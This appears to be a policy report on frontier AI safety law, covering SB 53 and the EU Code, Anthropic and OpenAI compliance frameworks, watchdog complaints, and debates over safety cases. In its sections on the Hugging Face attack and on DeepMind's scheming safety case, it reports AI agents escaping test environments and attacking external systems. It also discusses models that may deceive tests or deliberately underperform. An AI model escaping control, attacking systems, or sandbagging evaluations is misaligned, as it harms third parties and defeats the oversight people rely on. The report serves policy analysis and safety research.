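Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework thirteen days before the law took effect. In its announcement, Anthropic said the framework covers a tiered system for evaluating models' capabilities, its approach to safeguards, its protection of model weights and its response to safety incidents.

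Anthropic kept its existing safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, alongside its compliance framework. The compliance framework is for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the older policy sets out what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law. In the introduction to version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic calls it "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks".

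The two documents cover different risks. The table follows Anthropic's own description of them in July 2026.

| Risk | Compliance framework | Responsible Scaling Policy thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear threats | Yes | Not listed |
| Cyber offence | Yes | Not listed |
| Sabotage and loss of control | Yes | Yes, as misaligned AI in high-stakes settings |
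| Harmful manipulation | Yes | Not listed |
| Automated research, including AI research | Not listed | Yes |

Harmful manipulation did not appear in the December announcement. The Code specifies this risk and California's law doesn't, so Anthropic may have added it in order to use one framework for both. Outsiders can't easily confirm this because, as Zhu found, Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of the framework. That makes at least four versions in about nine months.

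SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the law. Anthropic has designated its compliance framework for that purpose, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaking a promise in the policy is probably not a breach of SB 53 unless the company also misled people about it.

In the December announcement, Anthropic praised the law for ensuring that companies can't quietly abandon their safety commitments. Two months later, it dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally, which was in its voluntary policy. Anthropic explained the change publicly and at length, so California's duty to publish a justification would have added little. But another company could drop a promise in its voluntary policy without telling anyone.

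Having a voluntary policy is sensible, because a company that risked a fine every time it fell short of an ambition would write down fewer ambitions. But the arrangement can confuse readers, because much of Anthropic's reputation for openness comes from its Risk Reports and their outside reviews, which are part of the policy that the company can change as it likes.

### OpenAI's account of its compliance

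OpenAI also has two documents, a voluntary policy called the Preparedness Framework and a compliance document called the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI says the latter applies relevant parts of the older approach to "specific regulatory obligations". The Frontier Governance Framework came out in May 2026, according to Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026).

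On July 31, two days before the AI Office could begin enforcing the rules, OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), which explains how its practices match the Code. The company lists testing before release, system cards, a network of outside testers, and a public specification of how its models should behave, and points to its two frameworks for decisions about risk, safeguards and incidents. Its main example is cybersecurity, where a trusted-access programme aims to reduce misuse while letting legitimate defenders use its most capable models.

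OpenAI's account is almost entirely descriptive. It gives no test results and doesn't claim that any particular model's risks are acceptable. It also doesn't mention that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment, which the company had disclosed that same month. The omission breaks no rule, because the Code doesn't require a public account of this kind. Still, a European reader might have expected to learn whether the escape had changed OpenAI's view of its safeguards.

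### A close reading of OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the fuller framework that it must give the AI Office. The part on deciding whether risk is acceptable has nine sentences. The table paraphrases each one and marks whether it describes a practice, reports something that happened or argues for a conclusion.

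| | What OpenAI writes | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evaluations inform whether a model's risks are within acceptable levels | Describes |
| 2 | Better tools may draw out more ability later, so a test result is a minimum and not a ceiling | Argues |
| 3 | The company considers the scale and probability of harm and whether its safeguards are sufficient | Describes |
| 4 | It reviews the risk tiers and includes "appropriate safety margins" | Describes |
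| 5 | It has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out | Reports |
| 6 | Before release, models take tests that indicate whether they may have reached a new tier | Describes |
| 7 | Some tests can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but cannot establish that it has | Argues |
| 8 | The company also considers expert testing, consultations and third-party evaluations | Describes |
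| 9 | The conclusion reflects a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence | Describes |

Six of the nine sentences are descriptions, two are arguments and one is a report. Both arguments are sound, but they are about how to interpret tests, not how much risk OpenAI will accept, and the framework doesn't define "acceptable". The reporting sentence doesn't include a model name, date or score.

The sentence closest to a safety case comes later, in the part on safeguards, where OpenAI writes that it documents "a justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable" and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. The wording follows Measure 7.2 of the Code almost exactly. The public text does not include the justification itself.

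That sentence may have more legal force in California than OpenAI intended, because SB 53 requires the company to follow its published framework. If the company released a model without writing the justification, the attorney general could plausibly sue, at least where the risk also meets the state's definition of catastrophic risk.

OpenAI gives fuller reasons for what it leaves out. It concentrates on biological and chemical threats rather than nuclear ones because building a nuclear weapon takes classified expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment, and because nobody can fully study nuclear threats outside a classified setting. An outsider can dispute that reasoning, for example by asking whether a model might help with the specialised equipment.

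The company sets no tiers for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. This is reasonable for influence operations, which depend heavily on who runs them and how. But the Code requires measurable tiers for this risk too, so the AI Office should expect to find some in the full framework.

The cyber tiers are also hard to measure. A model reaches the second tier if, among other things, it automates entire operations against "reasonably hardened targets", and testers could easily disagree about which targets qualify. METR's suggested cyber tier, which a developer can test directly, leaves much less room for disagreement.

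OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. If that level corresponds to the third and highest cyber tier in the compliance framework, Astra has reached every tier. OpenAI would then need to add a fourth, because the Code requires at least one tier that a model has not reached.

In a few places OpenAI's commitments are looser than the Code's. OpenAI says it "may" obtain input from outside experts, whereas the Code requires independent evaluators unless an exception applies. OpenAI would also skip the six-monthly update of a Model Report if the model's capabilities had not materially changed, but the Code's exception also requires the model's tendencies and tools to be unchanged.

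### How twelve frameworks scored

In a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues, then at SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment), with "we will" scoring higher than "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. The overall score gives equal weight to four areas.

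| Developer | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
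| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practice combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Cohere came last with 8%. The bottom row shows what a company would score if it copied the best of the twelve companies' commitments on each criterion. A typical company could triple its score this way.

Companies were weakest in areas central to a safety case. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to anything measurable. Without a stated tolerance, an outsider can't judge whether the thresholds and safeguards are strict enough. Almost no company had a process for finding risks it hadn't already listed. For loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply.

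The gap between the best commitments and the typical ones was widest in governance. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The Code addresses both directly, so signatories should do better on them in the frameworks they give the AI Office.

These scores measure what companies write, so a careful company that writes little will score badly. A company can also score well for having a threshold even if it sets the threshold far too high. Companies don't always keep their commitments, either. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 in 2025 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. They also note that Grok 4 exceeded cyber thresholds in a draft of xAI's framework, and that the final version, published the month after the model, omitted them.

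The ranking also depends on the method. Meta ranks just ahead of Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check the reasons for G42's scores.

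The study's larger limitation here is that it doesn't cover the two compliance frameworks. It scored OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and a version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic has since replaced. No later study appears to have applied the same criteria to the newer documents. Zhu's work on silent revisions instead examines how openly companies change their texts. OpenAI's compliance framework would probably gain points for covering harmful manipulation but few for risk tolerance.

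### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, argued that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework this rating required extra safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

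According to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, OpenAI responded that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report it published with the model. It also said its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy.

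Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release, and that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI's factual claim is the weaker part of its defence. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. In a safety case, that uncertainty would count against releasing the model without the safeguards. A few months later, OpenAI wrote in its compliance framework that it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they did. The dispute is over whether the proxy tests were enough to rule that out in this case.

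OpenAI is in a better position legally, because a prosecutor would have to show that the company broke its own framework, and a vague framework makes that difficult. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the release as part of a pattern in which commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with shipping a model. The group also objects that companies write the standards that others judge them by. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, pointed out that SB 53 deliberately allows this. A company may choose almost any plan, so breaking it is more embarrassing.

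### The missing risk tiers

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three more violations, involving a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Forlini, the system cards for these models did not mention the tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework and had no sections matching its four risk categories. The Midas Project was particularly concerned about loss of control, because OpenAI's agents had recently escaped from a test.

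OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It said it had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

How closely the compliance framework matches the Preparedness Framework depends on the risk. For biological and chemical weapons, the compliance framework's second tier uses nearly the same words as "high" in the Preparedness Framework, and its third tier nearly the same words as "critical", so a reader can convert one rating into the other. For loss of control, the Preparedness Framework's category covers only AI self-improvement, while the compliance framework also covers deception and evading human control.

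In its compliance framework, OpenAI doesn't expressly promise to publish a tier for every model. It says it publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports. But SB 53 separately requires large developers to summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks. OpenAI therefore owed the public a summary if it assessed loss of control under its framework, and may have broken the framework if it made no such assessment. Its best reply would be that the system cards contain the relevant results under other headings.

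The maximum penalty for three violations would be $3 million. OpenAI could avoid the argument in future by including a short table in each system card, listing the model's tier for each risk and the evidence for it.

### Official action

California does not appear to have taken public action on either complaint. Its investigation of OpenAI arose from the break-in at Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened the investigation in August 2026 and served a subpoena on the company at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The department said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

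California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

The California Department of Justice alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents were escaping. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight. No court has yet ruled on these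 allegations.

California's first big lawsuit over a developer's safety assurances relies on laws much older than SB 53, the state's AI statute. The front page of the complaint cites the unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws but not SB 53, which is consistent with Senator Wiener's admission that SB 53 failed to cover the incident. SB 53 could still play a part, because the unfair-competition law covers business practices that break other statutes.

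The clearest public sign of a possible breach in Europe is that OpenAI filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed this. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. It is less certain whether OpenAI had to file a report, because the AI Act requires one only for a "serious incident" and does not make entirely clear how serious an incident must be.

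## Whether a duty to argue works better than a duty to describe

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about what OpenAI's framework meant, and nobody had to establish whether the model was safe enough to release. Supporters of a duty to argue want the law to require developers to answer that question. Supporters of a duty to describe doubt that anyone can answer it reliably yet, and prefer accurate test results to a confident conclusion.

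### The case for requiring an argument

A duty to argue puts the burden of proof on the developer. The cyber developer never tested whether attackers could reuse a trick that defeats its filters. If it only had to describe its practices, it could report that the filters stop 85% of harmful requests, and an outsider who suspected a problem would have to prove it without access to the system. If it had to argue that a large-scale attack is unlikely, the missing test would count against it. That seems fair, because the developer has the model, the records and the money to run the test.

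Plain disclosure also lets the company choose which facts to report. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded this in September 2026 about the company's own reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). A company that writes an argument can also leave things out, but a reader can work out what evidence the conclusion needs and check whether it is there.

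A duty to argue can also remain useful as methods change. Suppose a law passed in 2025 had required every developer to publish its model's score on a particular biology test. Legislators would have to choose a new test once the leading models all scored near 100%. A duty to justify the risk would need no amendment, because the developer would have to find better evidence. Feakins and colleagues describe safety cases as part of "goal-setting" regulation, in which the law sets an aim and the company chooses and defends its method. They object to a proposal to turn AI safety arguments into fixed standards, because this would remove the flexibility that justifies using safety cases.

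### The case for plain disclosure

Describing a test takes less work than defending a conclusion, and it gives readers results they can compare. If five companies each report how often novices succeed with and without their model's help, anyone can rank the models. Essays on why the risk is acceptable are much harder to rank, especially when each company defines "acceptable" for itself.

An official conclusion that "the risk is acceptable" may also reassure people more than the evidence warrants, because customers and politicians will remember the verdict and forget the assumptions. A bare statement that a model solved 76 of 200 hacking challenges at least contains no such verdict.

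The most serious objection is that the science is too young to support firm conclusions about a model's risks. In the same September essay, Amodei wrote that more intelligent models are better at deceiving tests, so they "may *appear* aligned while having serious problems that go undetected", and that researchers understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside them. *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), a conservative opinion piece in The Patriot Post, uses these admissions against his proposals for regulation. If a developer can't tell whether its model has deceived its tests, a law that demands a firm conclusion may only produce false confidence. Greenblatt, an AI alignment researcher, argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply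 that a properly made safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

The science is too immature for a law to demand certainty, but that is a weaker reason not to demand an argument. A company that releases a model has already concluded, at least privately, that the risk is worth taking. If its evidence is poor, the public has more reason to want to see its reasoning. A law could let the developer say that it is 70% confident in a step and explain what it could not test. The false reassurance comes mostly from treating an argument as proof that the model is safe.

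### Offshore safety cases after Piper Alpha

Britain's offshore oil industry moved from detailed rules to compulsory safety cases after a disaster killed 167 people on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform. A government inspector had visited the platform in June 1988. On July 6, the night shift started a pump without knowing that maintenance workers had replaced its safety valve with a temporary cover. Gas condensate leaked from the cover and exploded, and the fire burst the gas pipelines that connected Piper Alpha to neighbouring platforms.

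Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that the inspections had been too superficial to test the platform's safety. He recommended that every operator submit a safety case to the regulator. Regulations passed in 1992 required operators to show that they had identified the hazards that could cause a major accident, had reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable, and had a sound system for managing safety. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) took over enforcement from the government department that also promoted oil production. An installation could not lawfully operate until the HSE had accepted its safety case, whereas the AI laws give regulators no power to reject a developer's case.

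It is hard to establish whether the regime saved lives. Britain has had no platform disaster as large since, and larger oil and gas leaks became much less common over the following decades. But at about the same time, the government also required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines and gave workers elected safety representatives. Disasters of this size are also rare. Britain had one in the 21 years from the start of North Sea gas production in 1967 to 1988. Even at that rate, there would be about a 20% chance of none in the 33 years since the regulations took effect.

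Studies of the regime have relied heavily on opinion. A literature review by the consultancy Vectra for the HSE collected "perceived" benefits and disadvantages of British safety cases, and Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, found few measurements of their effect in a 2011 review of the field. The HSE's own inspections of nearly 100 installations between 2004 and 2007 found that companies differed widely in how well they maintained safety-critical equipment, even though every installation had an accepted safety case.

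The legal scholar Rena Steinzor argued in 2011 against copying the system in the United States, partly because American regulators lacked the resources to scrutinise operators' arguments. The same worry applies to the AI Office. If its staff don't have time to read developers' arguments, those arguments will achieve little more than descriptions would, and they take more work to write.

### The Nimrod Review

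A safety case can also fail completely. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The design had contained this danger for decades, but BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had missed it in the safety case it finished for the Nimrod fleet the year before.

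Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", and did not make this clear to its customer, the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, did not check the work properly.

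AI developers could easily make the same mistake. A company that has sold a series of chatbots without a catastrophe will be tempted to assume that its next model is safe and then look for documents to support that conclusion. The Code's "similarly safe or safer" route even lets a developer compare a new model with an older one that never had a written justification.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, have people who knew the aircraft write them, and rename them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. An influential paper on frontier AI has since suggested that officials review a risk case alongside each safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that engineers originally meant risk cases to replace safety cases, not to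 accompany them. This objection concerns the history of the term and doesn't show that a written case against release would be useless.

### Leveson's argument about confirmation bias

In her 2011 paper on the use of safety cases in certification and regulation, Leveson argues that engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe, because people who set out to show that it is safe tend to notice supporting evidence and explain away the rest. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. The cyber developer's staff, asked to explain why an attack would fail, calculated a 0.14% chance of success. If someone had asked them how an attack might succeed, they would probably have thought of reusable tricks within minutes.

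Leveson also points to a different approach, the SUBSAFE programme, which the US Navy set up after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963. It requires frequent audits and documented, objective evidence that critical parts and work meet fixed requirements. The Navy has not lost a submarine certified under the programme. But SUBSAFE covers a narrow set of well-understood dangers, mainly flooding and failure to recover from it. It would be hard to copy for general-purpose AI models, because nobody has a comparable list of requirements that would keep one from causing a catastrophe.

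Defenders of safety cases make two main replies. First, a company that only describes its work can still be biased, since the same staff choose the tests and decide when to stop testing. Second, good practice already includes looking for flaws in the argument. Engineers can record "defeaters", specific reasons a step in the argument might be wrong, and must answer each one or openly accept the remaining doubt. An independent reviewer can then challenge the whole argument.

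Both replies concede Leveson's point that the author of a safety case is a poor judge of it. A law that requires an argument but doesn't require anyone to challenge it leaves out the more valuable half of the method. The Code asks for outside testers, but it doesn't ask for outsiders to critique the justification.

### What reviewers found in DeepMind's safety case

A review published in April 2026 gives an idea of what such a critic would find. In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues examined that case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), using a method from older safety-critical industries. They followed Leveson's advice and tried to show that the model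 was not safe to deploy.

DeepMind argues that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and of its circumstances) to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. If both claims are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, so the reviewers looked at the support for each claim.

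| Step | DeepMind's support | The reviewers' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm requires situational awareness | Two papers, presented as expert consensus | They show that awareness matters for safety, but not that this level is the minimum |
| Severe harm requires top human-level stealth | Ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing such harm | An intuitive analogy without worked examples |
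| The model lacks that stealth | Results of tests designed by DeepMind | Moderate support on those tasks, weak support for real use |
| The model lacks situational awareness | Results of tests designed by DeepMind | Moderate support on those tasks, weak support for real use |

The reviewers cite two accidents against the claim about stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a bad software release. Both accidents required only access to an important system and controls that failed, without any stealth.

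CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which starts at $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths. Neither case involved someone trying to cause damage while colleagues could see their work, which is the situation DeepMind had in mind. Still, the CrowdStrike failure shows that a single change can pass ordinary checks and do enormous damage, so a scheming model might need to hide only one such change.

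Some basic information was missing as well:

- a definition of "severe harm";
- whether the argument covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and guardrails;
- whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees;
- how long the argument would remain valid, given that DeepMind was working to improve some of the abilities the model was supposed to lack;
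- proof that the model had not deliberately underperformed in its tests;
- the size of the risks that DeepMind itself had identified as possible flaws in the argument, and why it accepted them.

A Model Report should give a regulator some of this, such as how people use the model and when the justification would fail. But the Code doesn't require developers to explain how each test supports a claim, and the reviewers found some of the most important weaknesses in that link.

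The reviewers judged DeepMind's safety case by the standard for a real deployment decision, although they could not tell whether the company had used it to make one or had written it purely as research. They also had little contact with DeepMind, which might have answered some of their questions. They praise the company for publishing an unusually explicit argument, and they could find the flaws only because it did so. A model card reporting that Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed most of the stealth tests would have contained no claim about human oversight for them to challenge.

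The work took six people about one day a week for three months. Working full time, the same team would need about three weeks for one round of comments on one kind of risk. The AI Office may receive a justification on the day of release, covering at least four kinds of risk. To review the reasoning this thoroughly, it will have to start from drafts or concentrate on the steps that matter most. Barrett and colleagues suggest rejecting an incomplete case early and asking for the missing information before spending more time on it.

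They also wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that DeepMind had relied too much on its tests, on human oversight, and on checking the finished model instead of how it was built. These resemble the risk cases that Feakins and colleagues dismiss, but they were useful in this review because they reduced a long list of doubts to a few objections that a developer could answer.

### Proposals to let a government block a model

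A critic can find a fatal flaw in a developer's reasoning and still have no way to stop the release. The EU can restrict models, but the US state laws contain no procedure for rejecting a developer's reasoning before release. In 2026 several American proposals tried to add one, and they differ mainly over who must prove what.

Anthropic was the first large developer to call for stricter rules. In June, Amodei wrote that it was "time to go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation of AI" (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said officials should have the power to "block or deter" releases that carry a serious danger of catastrophe, but warned against "overly broad or heavy-handed" regulation. In July, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives. The bill would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits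 and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's test for blocking a model. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent. It must involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the risk meets this test, and no other agency could suspend a model.

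Under this bill, uncertainty protects the developer. If Commerce suspected that attackers could reuse a trick against the cyber developer's filters, it would have to prove that an imminent disaster could follow. The developer, having never tested whether the trick was reusable, could win by pointing out that nobody had shown it was. A British offshore operator would have to fill the same gap in its safety case before starting work.

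*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) collects safety advocates' criticisms of the bill. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode noted that the bill doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves, so Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The bill would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois and stop state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Hashim does consider its provisions on security and on models that escape containment better than the FRONTIER Act's.

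One reason to involve a court is that an agency that could block a model on its own authority might do so to punish a company for political reasons. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the bill with that fear in mind. But independent judges could protect companies from such abuse even if the developer had to prove its case. An Anthropic spokesperson called the bill's contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The company later said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would be revised.

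*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, six weeks after the leak, outlines legislation that goes considerably further. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that officials could block releases, internal use and even training if a model presented "an unacceptable risk to the public", subject to a "well-defined administrative process". Licensing would address Bullock's objection, and the outline does not repeat the requirement that the danger be imminent. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants federal law to be "a floor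 rather than a ceiling", so states could go further in most areas.

The phrase "unacceptable risk" leaves open whether an agency must show that the risk is unacceptable or the developer must show that it isn't. OpenAI's leaders came closer to the second reading on the same day. They proposed that developers prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

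Opponents of regulation object to its cost and doubt the government's competence. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that would ruin companies building small custom models. This is a strong objection to applying such rules to every developer, but a much weaker one if the rules cover only those that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training, for whom a review of four person-months is a minor expense. The Patriot Post argues that officials almost certainly understand these models no better than their makers do, and lack the decades of experience that aviation and drug regulators have.

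Officials can find flaws in a developer's argument without understanding the model better than the developer does. Barrett and colleagues found several from outside DeepMind, with little help from the company. But officials do need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposal under which a federal body would evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block it, and developers could go ahead if the evaluators missed a deadline. The strength of such a check depends on the agency's capacity to keep up.

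Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to act and companies should remain liable for harm, but doubts his premise that careful work can make the risks very small. If Mowshowitz is right, a government that demanded a convincing argument might have to reject every advanced model. Barrett and colleagues similarly write that behavioural tests alone cannot justify such a high-stakes decision when nobody can see inside the model. Amodei considers a general halt neither feasible nor desirable, so for him the standard of proof must be one that a careful developer can meet.

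The offshore rule's "reasonably practicable" test is a possible standard. It requires an operator to keep reducing a risk until the money, time or effort needed to do more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The cyber developer might need only an afternoon to test whether a trick works twice, so a regulator could reject its argument just for leaving out that test, without demanding proof that the model is safe. The rule helps less when a model remains very dangerous after its developer has done everything practicable. In that case, someone would still have to set an upper limit on the risk.
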